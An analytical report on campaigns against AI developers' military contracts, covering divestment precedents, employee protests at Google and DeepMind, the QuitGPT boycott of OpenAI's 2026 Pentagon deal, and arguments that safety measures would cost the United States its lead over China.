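Divestment campaigners ask investors such as pension funds and banks to sell their shares in a company. The sale takes no money from the company, because another investor buys the shares. It can hurt the company only indirectly, by damaging its reputation or by lowering its share price, which makes raising new money more expensive.

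Economists have mostly found that activist campaigns have little financial effect on the companies they target. A 1999 article by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that the boycott of apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on the share prices of companies that did business there. *The Impact of Impact Investing*, a more recent paper by Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, calculates that investors who shun a company change its cost of capital too little to affect its decisions. Neither study was about arms makers, but the reasoning should apply at least as well to companies whose main customer pays reliably.

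Campaigners usually cite Textron as a counterexample. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counted nearly $12.5 billion that financial institutions had invested in the company. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* says financial pressure probably influenced the decision to stop. Textron mentioned orders and export approvals when it explained the decision. Investors may have played a part, but the known facts can be explained without them.

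European investors have also become more willing to buy defence shares since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. SEB, a Swedish bank, had recently barred its funds from the industry but lifted the ban for some of them that spring. In 2024 the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, stopped requiring projects with both military and civilian uses to earn most of their revenue from civilians. It made more defence projects eligible for its loans in 2025, but still excluded weapons and ammunition. The European Commission said that year that its sustainable finance rules do not stop investors from buying defence shares.

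Investors who had avoided the whole arms industry on principle changed their minds when they felt threatened, but the Commission kept an exception for weapons banned by treaty, including cluster bombs. Governments have been less consistent. Lithuania left the cluster bomb treaty in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

### What the successes share

Dow, GE and Textron all had other businesses that mattered more to them than the weapon being protested. Dow and GE also sold branded consumer goods, which shoppers could buy from a competitor instead. Textron had few consumer customers, but a treaty had made its weapon hard to sell. Elbit had none of these weaknesses, and campaigners against it relied on making individual sites expensive to run.

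None of the four campaigns stopped a government from having a weapon it wanted. Campaigners who want to keep a particular company out of a weapons programme might count the GE campaign as a victory, but those who want fewer such weapons in the world would have more reason to copy the campaign for the cluster bomb treaty.

These cases probably also make pressure look more effective than it is, because people remember campaigns that ended with a company leaving. Protesters have opposed Lockheed Martin for decades without getting it to stop making weapons.

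### How far AI developers resemble arms makers

The July 2025 Pentagon award to OpenAI was worth at most $200 million. OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole award in one year, it would have been no more than 1 per cent of that revenue.

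| Company | What the figure measures | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Chemical, late 1960s | Napalm | About 0.5% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Maximum value of its July 2025 Pentagon award | 1% at most |
| General Electric, 1991 | Aerospace division, including nuclear weapons parts | About 9% |
| Lockheed Martin, 2025 | All sales to the Pentagon | 63% |

The rows measure slightly different things, and the Pentagon has not published the price of OpenAI's 2026 agreement for classified networks. But the gap is so large that even a much bigger contract would leave OpenAI closer to Dow than to Lockheed Martin. To reach Lockheed Martin's 63 per cent while keeping $20 billion of other sales, OpenAI would need about $34 billion a year from the Pentagon, more than twice what the Pentagon budgeted for AI and autonomy in 2026.

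A consumer boycott can threaten more of OpenAI's revenue than the Pentagon supplies, so QuitGPT, a 2026 campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, is closer to the GE boycott than to anything activists could organise against Lockheed Martin. Institutional customers could matter even more, as they may have at GE. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and losing a contract with a university or city may cost it as much as losing thousands of individual subscribers.

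Investors also have more influence over AI developers than over established arms makers. Lockheed Martin profits from its government work and seldom needs new shareholders, but AI developers must keep raising enormous sums to build data centres. However, the lenders who turned OpenAI down did so for commercial reasons. Few lenders will refuse a profitable deal on principle, so campaigners would have to show that a dispute was making the company a worse risk.

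The comparison is less encouraging for campaigners who want safer models. Activists asked Dow, GE and Textron each to give up a product it could do without. OpenAI could likewise drop its Pentagon work, but a demand to test models for longer or develop them more slowly affects nearly everything it sells. A company might therefore give up a military contract and still fight a safety law as hard as it can. AI models also lack the stigma of napalm or cluster bombs, and no treaty bans them.

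### What would make the resemblance closer

AI developers would become harder to pressure if government money grew faster than their other sales. This could happen without a huge rise in defence spending, for example if consumer demand fell and left a developer with little except its federal contracts. Federal loan guarantees of the kind Sarah Friar suggested in 2025 would protect a developer from nervous lenders, much as Congress protected Lockheed. A rule limiting the most powerful models to government users would remove ordinary customers from that part of the business.

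A developer could also build a separate division of people with security clearances. It would probably fill the division with employees who wanted to do military work, and objections from the rest of the company would matter less. Some AI companies are already closer to arms makers. Palantir has never depended on the public for its sales, and SpaceX, which sells xAI's chatbot, also launches military satellites.

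Dependence on the government would also give officials more power over the company. Lockheed Martin warns investors in its report that Washington can cancel its contracts at will, and a developer that got most of its revenue from federal work would have been in far worse trouble than Anthropic was in 2026. Campaigners would find it harder to hurt such a developer, but it could hardly refuse the Pentagon anything.

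## Can employees still stop military and government contracts?

In 2018 Google employees got the company to give up a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. Staff at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have since protested other military and government contracts, but none of those protests has won as much. In April 2026 Google agreed to supply AI for classified military work, within days of a letter from more than 600 employees asking it to refuse.

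### Project Maven

Google supplied Maven with AI that detected and analysed objects in video from military drones. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to the work in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Many of her colleagues feared that the military would use the AI to choose people to kill. About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". At least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web.

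Google first defended the work, saying its software only flagged images for people to review. In June 2018 it told staff it would not renew the contract, which expired in March 2019, and it published the principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

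The Next Web puts the value of the Maven contract at a few million dollars, but Google's sales staff had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, according to emails that The Intercept published in 2018. Pichai therefore gave up a promising line of business, though not one that Google already depended on.

He did not give up military customers, and the Pentagon continued Maven after Palantir replaced Google. The military has reportedly used the system to select targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

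### Protests that won less

In November 2018 Microsoft won a US Army contract worth up to $479 million to adapt its HoloLens headset, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees, for combat. The following February more than 50 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an outside ethics board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told CNN that the company would not withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies". Microsoft had already said that employees could ask to move off projects they objected to. It kept the contract, and in 2021 the Army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $22 billion over ten years. Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril in 2025, but this followed years of technical trouble and was not because of the protest.

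Google took a much harder line with staff who opposed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which it and Amazon supply the Israeli government and military with cloud computing and AI. On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, demanding that the company drop the contract. Google kept the contract and called the police, who arrested nine people. It then fired 28 employees, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). The organisers put the total at about 50 and said that some of those fired had only been bystanders, while Google said that all of them had taken part in disrupting work.

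The dismissals spread news of the contract. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind in London, first heard of Nimbus when Google fired the Americans, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She later helped organise a union there.

Microsoft made its partial concession in September 2025, when it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees who wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, had spent more than a year interrupting company events and had occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of the employees. Smith announced the cutoff after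 an internal review, saying that Microsoft does not allow customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company's other contracts with the Israeli military continued.

Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which probably did more than the sit-ins to bring about the review. Microsoft also had an enforceable usage restriction, and the customer was a foreign military unit, so nobody could accuse the company of abandoning American soldiers. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

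### The letters and resignations of 2026

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. They wanted their own companies to hold to the same limits. OpenAI's leaders said publicly that they shared those limits but then signed their own agreement with the Pentagon.

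*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many OpenAI employees objected and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers were cancelling their subscriptions at the same time, so the staff can claim only some of the credit. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nolan that the published part of OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. Dissent may therefore have improved OpenAI's terms, but OpenAI has published only a small part of the contract, and other clauses may weaken the guarantee.

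Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop a similar agreement from inside the company, as he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). In a day or two he collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner also sent Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to oversee the military's use of Google's models. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner.

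On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, as AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported. The organisers considered Google's proposed safeguards unenforceable. The signatories also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

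Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Google signed the agreement within days but never announced it internally, and that he learned of it from a group chat. Managers told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that about a thousand people had signed the letter by 4 May, but Google did not reopen the contract. Turner found no binding concession to staff in the contract.

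Turner left on 9 June. A Google director also resigned that month over the Pentagon contracts, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Liguori had taken sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the agreement. She resigned in October over the company's American and Israeli military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She objected to what the military could do with present AI systems, while other researchers left AI companies in 2026 because they feared what future systems might do.

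### Why staff have less influence

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025. Nearly 5 per cent of the workforce signed the 2018 Maven petition, compared with about 0.5 per cent for the 2026 letter. The Maven petition circulated for longer, which explains some of the difference, but probably not much.

Secrecy explains a good deal of the difference. Fong-Jones could alert thousands of colleagues to Maven because Google had an unusually open internal network. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says the company afterwards closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said that in 2026 many employees had not heard of the classified agreement or the letter against it. The work is also harder to protest against because staff will not learn about particular operations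 on a classified network, whereas in 2018 they could picture a drone and a target.

Some employees were probably also afraid of losing their jobs. Laura Nolan attributes this to layoffs, cost-cutting and managers' hope that AI will replace engineers. Engineers who could once resign and expect several job offers now have to think harder about leaving. The Nimbus dismissals gave Google's staff another reason for caution. A third of the April letter's signatories asked to remain anonymous because, according to The Next Web, they feared retaliation. tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian report of a Guardian story, says a DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin is suing Google, claiming it dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its work for Israel. Google disputes this.

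But fear cannot explain why Google ignored the employees who did sign. In 2018, a company that refused a military contract lost the work and perhaps some goodwill at the Pentagon. By April 2026, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing the same kind of terms Google was offered, and Anthropic's court case was still undecided. Nolan reports that Google could argue that refusing posed serious legal and business risks. Google also sells cloud services to many companies that supply the Pentagon, and a similar label might have driven them away.

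Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to put their models on classified networks. Staff could answer that if Google had joined Anthropic in refusing, the Pentagon would have had fewer good models to choose from and might have accepted limits. Turner hoped to bring this about by delaying Google's signature until other companies and well-known scientists had taken Anthropic's side, but most of the scientists he approached stayed silent.

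Management's appeal to patriotism seems to have mattered least. Nothing suggests that the word "proudly" persuaded people who opposed the contract, and more of them signed the letter after Google had agreed to the contract. However, reporters have mostly interviewed protesters. Some of the tens of thousands of Google employees who did not sign may think that a democracy's armed forces should have the best AI available, or worry about China. No one has polled Google's staff about this, so the race argument's effect on employees is unknown. Managers may use patriotic language mainly for the Pentagon and the public.

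### Researchers who are hard to replace

Google can replace a software engineer more easily than a leading AI researcher. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's managers worry so much about people leaving that the company has not had layoffs for years. Steinhorn interviewed supporters of the union, and her publisher, The Worker Agency, is an advocacy firm. But Google has also given some researchers large bonuses and shares to keep them, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), so it must think they have some bargaining power.

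Turner thought very few people had this power. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might give way if about ten people it could hardly replace were ready to leave. He eventually focused on Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project, and asked him to use his influence against the agreement. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because such a threat would probably have won at least some binding terms. If Turner is right, nobody has tested whether a star researcher could stop a military contract.

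Dean left in August 2026, though he has not publicly given the Pentagon agreement as the reason. In one week that June, Google had also lost Noam Shazeer, another leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a lot of money, Google had fallen behind, and shares in a company about to go public could make them rich. OpenAI had its own classified agreement, so Shazeer was not leaving for a company that avoided military work.

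These departures show that researchers can hurt Google by leaving, but when they leave for money, Google learns little about how its staff view military contracts. The known protesters were also easier to replace. Turner worked on safety and Liguori on routing electricity through power grids, and neither resignation is known to have delayed a product. Researchers who dislike military contracts can move to Anthropic, where they will probably be paid well and won't have to organise anything. That makes it easier to resign in protest, but it removes colleagues who might have stayed to oppose the contracts.

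### The DeepMind union

In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition for their union and another, Unite. Only Communication Workers Union members could vote, so the result does not show what DeepMind's 1,000 or so London staff thought. If Google recognised the unions, it would have to negotiate with them for all those staff, and DeepMind would be the first frontier developer with a recognised union.

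The organisers wanted the US and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI. Nolan reported that they also asked Google to restore its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds. Some staff discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop work that improves Gemini.

On 19 May Google refused to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate and could agree to extend them, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to force recognition. By August the two sides were arguing over which employees the unions would represent.

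They also disagree about what the unions could negotiate. The request for recognition covered pay, hours and holidays. Business strategy and corporate governance were understood to fall outside collective bargaining, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Steinhorn reports that Google has since argued that staff can't use collective bargaining to decide which contracts or technologies they work on. The organisers still want a collective agreement that lets individuals refuse certain projects. Google might accept that more readily than a ban on military customers, because it could give the work to someone else. But an individual right to refuse would not have stopped the April agreement.

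British law protects strikers only when their dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or job duties. A strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract might fail that test, but one over whether managers can order an engineer to do military work would have a better chance of passing. The unions therefore have a legal reason, as well as a tactical one, to concentrate on the right to refuse military work.

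In November Google let another union, Prospect, hold meetings in its offices and contact about 7,000 of its British staff, but the agreement does not cover DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google said it had signed to comply with a new employment law. The agreement is weak evidence of whether Google would negotiate over weapons.

Liguori's resignation has probably achieved more than the union so far. When she left, she published her employment contract, which barred DeepMind researchers from criticising the company for life. She found no other frontier developer with such a strict clause. According to Steinhorn, Google is now looking to change the clause for existing staff as well. If it does, people who leave will be freer to describe their work, within the limits of confidentiality.

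By 1 December DeepMind's London staff, now about 1,200 people, were preparing for a formal ballot on union recognition. The unions need more votes for than against, and the organisers hope that over half the office will take part. A large majority would be the first good evidence of how many researchers, beyond those who signed letters, are willing to confront Google. It would also give managers a reason to take the threat of a research strike seriously, since Gemini needs constant work and Google is already trying to catch up with its rivals.

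## Did a Pentagon contract protect OpenAI from a consumer boycott?

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the government barred Anthropic for keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The next day, Americans deleted ChatGPT from their phones about four times as often as the day before. OpenAI's staff also protested, but customers could act more easily because they could leave in seconds and a rival had just publicly refused the Pentagon.

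### The agreement

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026), OpenAI named three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It claimed the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

This was technically plausible. The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on a drone. OpenAI said it kept full control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring programs around a model, and that its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be involved. Anthropic had no such means of checking how the Pentagon used Claude.

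The contract terms were weaker. The Pentagon could use the system "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to accept. The system could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, but officials can rewrite Pentagon policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the terms. However, the only Pentagon policy with a date in the extract OpenAI published is a 2023 directive, cited in a sentence about testing. The Intercept (2026) noted that neither side would release the contract itself.

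Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before he signed the Pentagon contract, and he admitted that the timing didn't "look great". On 2 March he wrote to staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

The same day, OpenAI published additional wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, such as phone location records. The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. Nolan cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Anthropic had sought similar guarantees and that its demands on surveillance were one of the main reasons its talks collapsed. The Pentagon therefore gave OpenAI, within three days, much of what it had apparently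 been unwilling to give Anthropic.

The new wording did not tighten the terms on autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" also allows analysts to pick up information about Americans while investigating someone else.

Documents released in September raised doubts about the technical safeguards too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 contract that asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the amendment. OpenAI says that this text was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract leaves it out. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer confirmed that The Intercept had received the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later.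 Accepting the wording would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise not to supply models with their "guardrails off". Customers deciding in March whether to leave could not have known about this.

### The app data

Most reports of the backlash relied on Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use and downloads. Its analyst Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous 30 days.

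Sensor Tower did not publish the number of people who deleted the app. If 10,000 Americans deleted it on the Friday, about 39,500 did so on the Saturday; if 100,000 did, the Saturday figure was about 395,000. Either Saturday figure would be small beside the 250.5 million people who used the mobile app every day worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*. Someone who deletes the app may keep using the website or forget to cancel a subscription. Uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their level over the previous month, which is a better sign of real anger because the rise lasted longer than a day.

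Lee's other US figures show how each app did over that weekend.

| Change from the previous day | Fri 27 February | Sat 28 February | Sun 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

The fall in ChatGPT's daily users was smaller than it looks. Many people use ChatGPT for work or study, so it probably has fewer users on Saturdays anyway, and Lee puts the drop from the previous week at only 2 per cent. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3 per cent on Monday 2 March.

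Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on the Saturday, and on the Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But the app ranked 124th on 28 January and had already climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February, before the dispute came to a head. Its downloads also jumped on the Friday, before most people could have heard about OpenAI's deal. Some of the new users probably came because of the publicity around Anthropic's refusal rather than because they objected to OpenAI. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

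### Who counted as a participant

QuitGPT, the campaign that got most of the credit, began in early February, before the Pentagon deal. Its organisers objected that Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and that the immigration agency ICE used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to screen job applicants. State backing could hardly protect OpenAI from critics who objected to its closeness to the government.

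SRF's *Boykott gegen ChatGPT*, a Swiss report on the campaign's first weeks, cited the organisers' figures of more than 17,000 people registered on their website and 700,000 who had expressed support. According to an unofficial copy of the website from mid-February, QuitGPT counted anyone who had joined there or shared the campaign on social media.

By 27 February the total had passed 1.2 million, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*. On 1 March the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an automatically generated summary, said more than 1.5 million people had mobilised against the agreement. Most of those people must have been counted before OpenAI announced the agreement.

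The claimed total soon rose to 2.5 million. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported that it included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. TechRounder noted that the website called the figure an estimate based on signatures, share counts and app data. Someone who signed, shared two posts and deleted the app could therefore be counted more than once.

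The boycott's organisers claimed 4.5 million participants but estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, or about 4 per cent of that total. They gave these figures in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information. They also said they had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, although the company had no publicly traded shares whose price could show this. Psst.org had not verified any of these figures.

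If each of the 200,000 had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost about $48 million a year, or a quarter of 1 per cent of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The 2025 Pentagon award was worth up to $200 million over two years, about twice the loss over the same period, before subtracting what the work cost OpenAI. The company could also have absorbed the loss without the award.

### What the backlash won

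The surveillance terms are the clearest concession. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman had approached the Pentagon about the change, and that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to the terms after widespread criticism but had not yet formally signed them. The contract seemed to be at risk unless they dealt with the issue. The Pentagon was probably more willing to agree because it had just lost Anthropic and needed another supplier.

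Customers were only partly responsible for OpenAI's decision to revise the contract. OpenAI's employees were objecting at the same time, and so were lawyers who had read the published terms. Their complaints were specific enough to turn into contract language, whereas deleting an app doesn't explain the customer's objection. QuitGPT's protest outside OpenAI's headquarters cannot have caused the change, because the organisers had planned it for 3 March, the day after Altman's announcement, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*. The uninstalls probably made the matter more urgent over the weekend.

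QuitGPT first demanded that OpenAI's executives stop giving money to Trump, Republicans and the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future. After the Pentagon deal, it also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI kept the contract, and the amendment met only some of the demand on surveillance. Brockman later withdrew a planned gift to the super PAC, but only after employees objected.

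OpenAI had defended the agreement partly by saying that potential adversaries were building AI into their own systems and the American military needed strong models. This is the argument about a race with China, though it doesn't name China. It did not prevent the backlash. It may have reassured some users who stayed, but nobody seems to have asked them.

### A rival to switch to

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argued in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that boycotts work when they are narrow and easy, citing those of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023. Giving up Amazon is hard for many Americans, while cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds and other chatbots are about as good. Anthropic had recently made switching easier by letting users import their saved "memory" from another chatbot. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose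 28 per cent on 27 February and another 25 per cent the next day, according to Lee, so some of the new users were willing to pay.

Anthropic's refusal also gave people a clear choice. If it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, angry ChatGPT users would have had to pick another company with a similar contract or a smaller service. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School complained to Nolan that the AI companies had let the administration play them off against one another when they could have stood together. Their failure to do so hurt Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it also made the boycott easy.

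The choice between companies was less clear-cut than it looked. Anthropic had wanted to keep its military contract and had agreed to drop most of its other limits. QuitGPT also listed Google's Gemini as an alternative, but Google signed its own Pentagon contract in April, with weaker known protections against surveillance.

### What lasted

Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, and a four-day spike cannot show whether people came back. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University quoted by SRF, said that boycotts rarely change a company's behavior unless they reach a critical mass, and 200,000 cancellations would be far short of that. In June, Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* described the chatbot as still enormously popular and the campaign as unlikely to slow AI adoption on its own.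 By then, OpenAI had reportedly filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, which a company losing customers quickly would have had reason to put off.

Changes in market share would not be enough to show whether the boycott worked. QuitGPT's own website said in February that ChatGPT was already losing share, so a further decline could have happened without the boycott. Anthropic's growth in 2026 is also weak evidence, since few of its business customers were choosing a supplier because of an online campaign.

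The boycott did not noticeably hurt OpenAI's government business either. In June, OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence contractor Booz Allen, and there were plans to offer ChatGPT to more than 3 million defence personnel, according to ExecutiveBiz (*Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*). The Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

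Campaigners may do better with institutions than with individual subscribers. One QuitGPT supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract that the organisers said was worth over a million dollars a year. About 4,000 people paying $20 a month would bring in the same amount, but campaigners would have to persuade each of them to cancel. The organisers did not say that the university had agreed.

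QuitGPT was still active in June, when its website claimed four million participants, a lower figure than its organisers had given Psst.org. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that police arrested 13 students in August after a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office. It is unclear whether the students had any connection with QuitGPT. The campaign seems to have had little press coverage since. Its organisers had said they would stop only when OpenAI met their demands, which it has not done. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to publish audited accounts, and campaigners could then compare their claims with its reported revenue.

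## Would safety measures cost the United States its lead over China?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches risks from AI, quotes the remark in a podcast episode about why Chinese models are so good. By his estimate, a safety demand that delayed American developers by one month would use up a ninth to a sixth of that lead. Many demands would delay them by much less than a month, though a few would delay them longer.

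### Five premises

Someone who rejects a safety demand because of China needs five things to be true:

1. China is racing for the same goal as American developers.
2. The American lead is small.
3. The measure would slow American developers noticeably.
4. China would not slow down too.
5. The United States could not regain a lost lead.

The claim that a lost lead is gone for good matters most, because otherwise a country that fell behind could catch up. In the *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) reports how Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, defends it. Brose says that a country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more, but that AI is different because developers use each generation of models to build the next. The country with the better models would therefore improve them faster, and the gap would keep growing. "There's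 such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable," he said. He wants developers to be as careful as possible but says "we cannot slow down".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the leader to develop weapons that could disable a rival's defences, perhaps including its nuclear forces, at little risk to itself. Anyone who thinks this is likely has good reason to worry about losing a lead of a few months.

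Even if all five were true, there would still be Abiri's question of whether getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

### Is China racing for the same goal?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He writes in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that Chinese leaders want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, while American developers are trying to build AGI first. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also describes China as concentrating on cheap models that are nearly as good as the best, largely because American export controls have left it short of chips.

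Some Chinese executives do want AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made it the company's main objective. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and that China must master advanced chips, but he also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan, thinks competition is more deeply built into Chinese policy than into American policy, where he considers the race partly a "rationalization".

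China's decisions about chips are better evidence of its intentions than its speeches. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top AI chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours. A government desperate to build superintelligence first would probably have taken the chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and warns that American policy could provoke it into doing so.

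China could still gain a great deal from AI without racing to AGI. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, by McDonald and Burrows, argues that deploying AI widely matters far more than having the most powerful model. If that is right, safety-testing a few powerful models would matter little to the outcome of the competition, while rules that discouraged hospitals or manufacturers from using AI could matter a lot.

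### How large is the lead?

Most recent estimates put the US lead over China at six or seven months. 80,000 Hours says the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. In August 2026, Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* reported that American experts thought China might be six months behind or less. Edelman said the lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you asked.

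ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. The analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The analyst therefore thinks the real lead is about two months longer.

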